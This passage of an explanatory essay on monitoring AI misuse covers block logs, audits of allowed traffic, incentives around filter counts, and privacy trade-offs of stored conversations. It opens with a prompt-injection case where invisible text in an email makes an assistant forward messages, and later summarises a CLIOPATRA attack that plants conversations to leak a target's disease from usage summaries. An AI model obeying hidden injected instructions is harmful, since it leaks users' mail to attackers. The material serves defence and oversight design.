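Next, investigators replay the 30 conversations with test mailboxes, 100 times each. The assistant forwards the message in 240 of 3,000 runs, or 8%. They then repeat the 3,000 runs with invisible text removed before the assistant reads the email. The attack fails every time, so its true success rate under these conditions is probably below 0.1%. They also consider asking users to approve each forwarded message, but decide not to rely on this alone, because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

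The company decides to remove invisible text permanently, train the classifier on the new examples and switch forwarding back on. It will close the signal if four weekly searches find no further successful attack. If an attacker switches to visible text, the searches may find it, but the 3,000 successful replays provide no evidence about that version.

### Does a company that sees all its traffic need a block log?

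A company with access to every conversation could better estimate how much misuse there is by studying the traffic directly than by studying the blocks. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time auditing the traffic.

The log is much more efficient than random sampling for finding examples of rare harm that the filter recognises. In the earlier calculation, 509 blocks contained nine harmful exchanges, while the same number of randomly chosen exchanges would contain 0.005 on average. The log can also outlast the text of the exchanges, so old records can show when a pattern began even after the text is gone.

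### Could the counts give companies bad incentives?

A company can improve its image by loosening its filter if journalists treat many blocks as a sign of a dangerous product, or by tightening the filter and advertising the result if they treat blocks as a sign of diligence. Nobody could tell from either change whether users were safer.

An audit of allowed conversations makes it easier to notice when a company loosens its filter. Suppose a filter catches 400 of 900 harmful conversations and misses 500. After the company loosens it, the filter catches 250 and misses 650. The number of harmful conversations blocked falls by more than a third, while the audit's estimate of missed harm should rise by 30%. To detect that rise reliably, the audit would have to find about 200 harmful conversations both before and after the change. If one allowed conversation in 2,000 is harmful, that means examining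 about 400,000 each time, so a small audit would provide little protection.

The company could also manipulate the audit by choosing a lenient reviewer. Williams and Scurrell, who both belonged to OpenAI's network of outside testers, want evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they examine. They acknowledge that audits can become a ritual that produces documents but not safety. As a reasonable compromise, the company could run the daily audit while an outside body chooses and relabels a random part of it. Regulators should avoid setting targets for the number of blocks, and a company that publishes this number should also publish its total use, the share of blocks that were correct and the estimate of missed harm.

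### Privacy and missing customers

Privacy is the most difficult objection, because the audit and the search for similar attacks both need stored conversations. Removing names is not enough. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that the company's tests found no identifiable private information in Clio's research results. But *CLIOPATRA* describes an attack in which someone plants conversations that Clio will group with a target's chat, then reads the group's summary. In the most successful test, the attacker identified the target's disease in 71% of cases, about twice as often as one who hadn't seen the summaries. Keeping the summaries inside the company reduces this danger, since an attacker needs access to them, but does not remove it.

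Businesses have objected to storage too, and Anthropic has changed its rules repeatedly. Its 30-day rule for the most capable models took effect on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule applied even to organisations that had previously arranged for no storage. On 1 September, Anthropic announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that monitoring data would move to customer-controlled cloud systems. Until those were ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

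Customers without stored text still appear in the counts of blocks and requests, but reviewers can't audit their allowed traffic. Their rate of missed harm may also differ from that of other customers. Anthropic reports that some misuse involves stolen business accounts, which are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. If 30% of conversations have no stored text and their rate of missed harm is ten times that of the others, a rate of 0.05% in the audited conversations means an overall rate of 0.185%, nearly four times as high.

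Storing conversations on the customer's side might solve part of this problem. A model could audit a random sample inside the customer's cloud and send back only the number of harmful conversations. Investigators could read the text if the customer agreed. The company would have to trust that nobody had altered the sample, and a thief who controlled the customer's systems might be able to delete the evidence. For customers who refuse even this, the company should publish their share of total use and leave them out of the estimate, because assuming that they resemble other customers could hide the accounts that attackers prefer.
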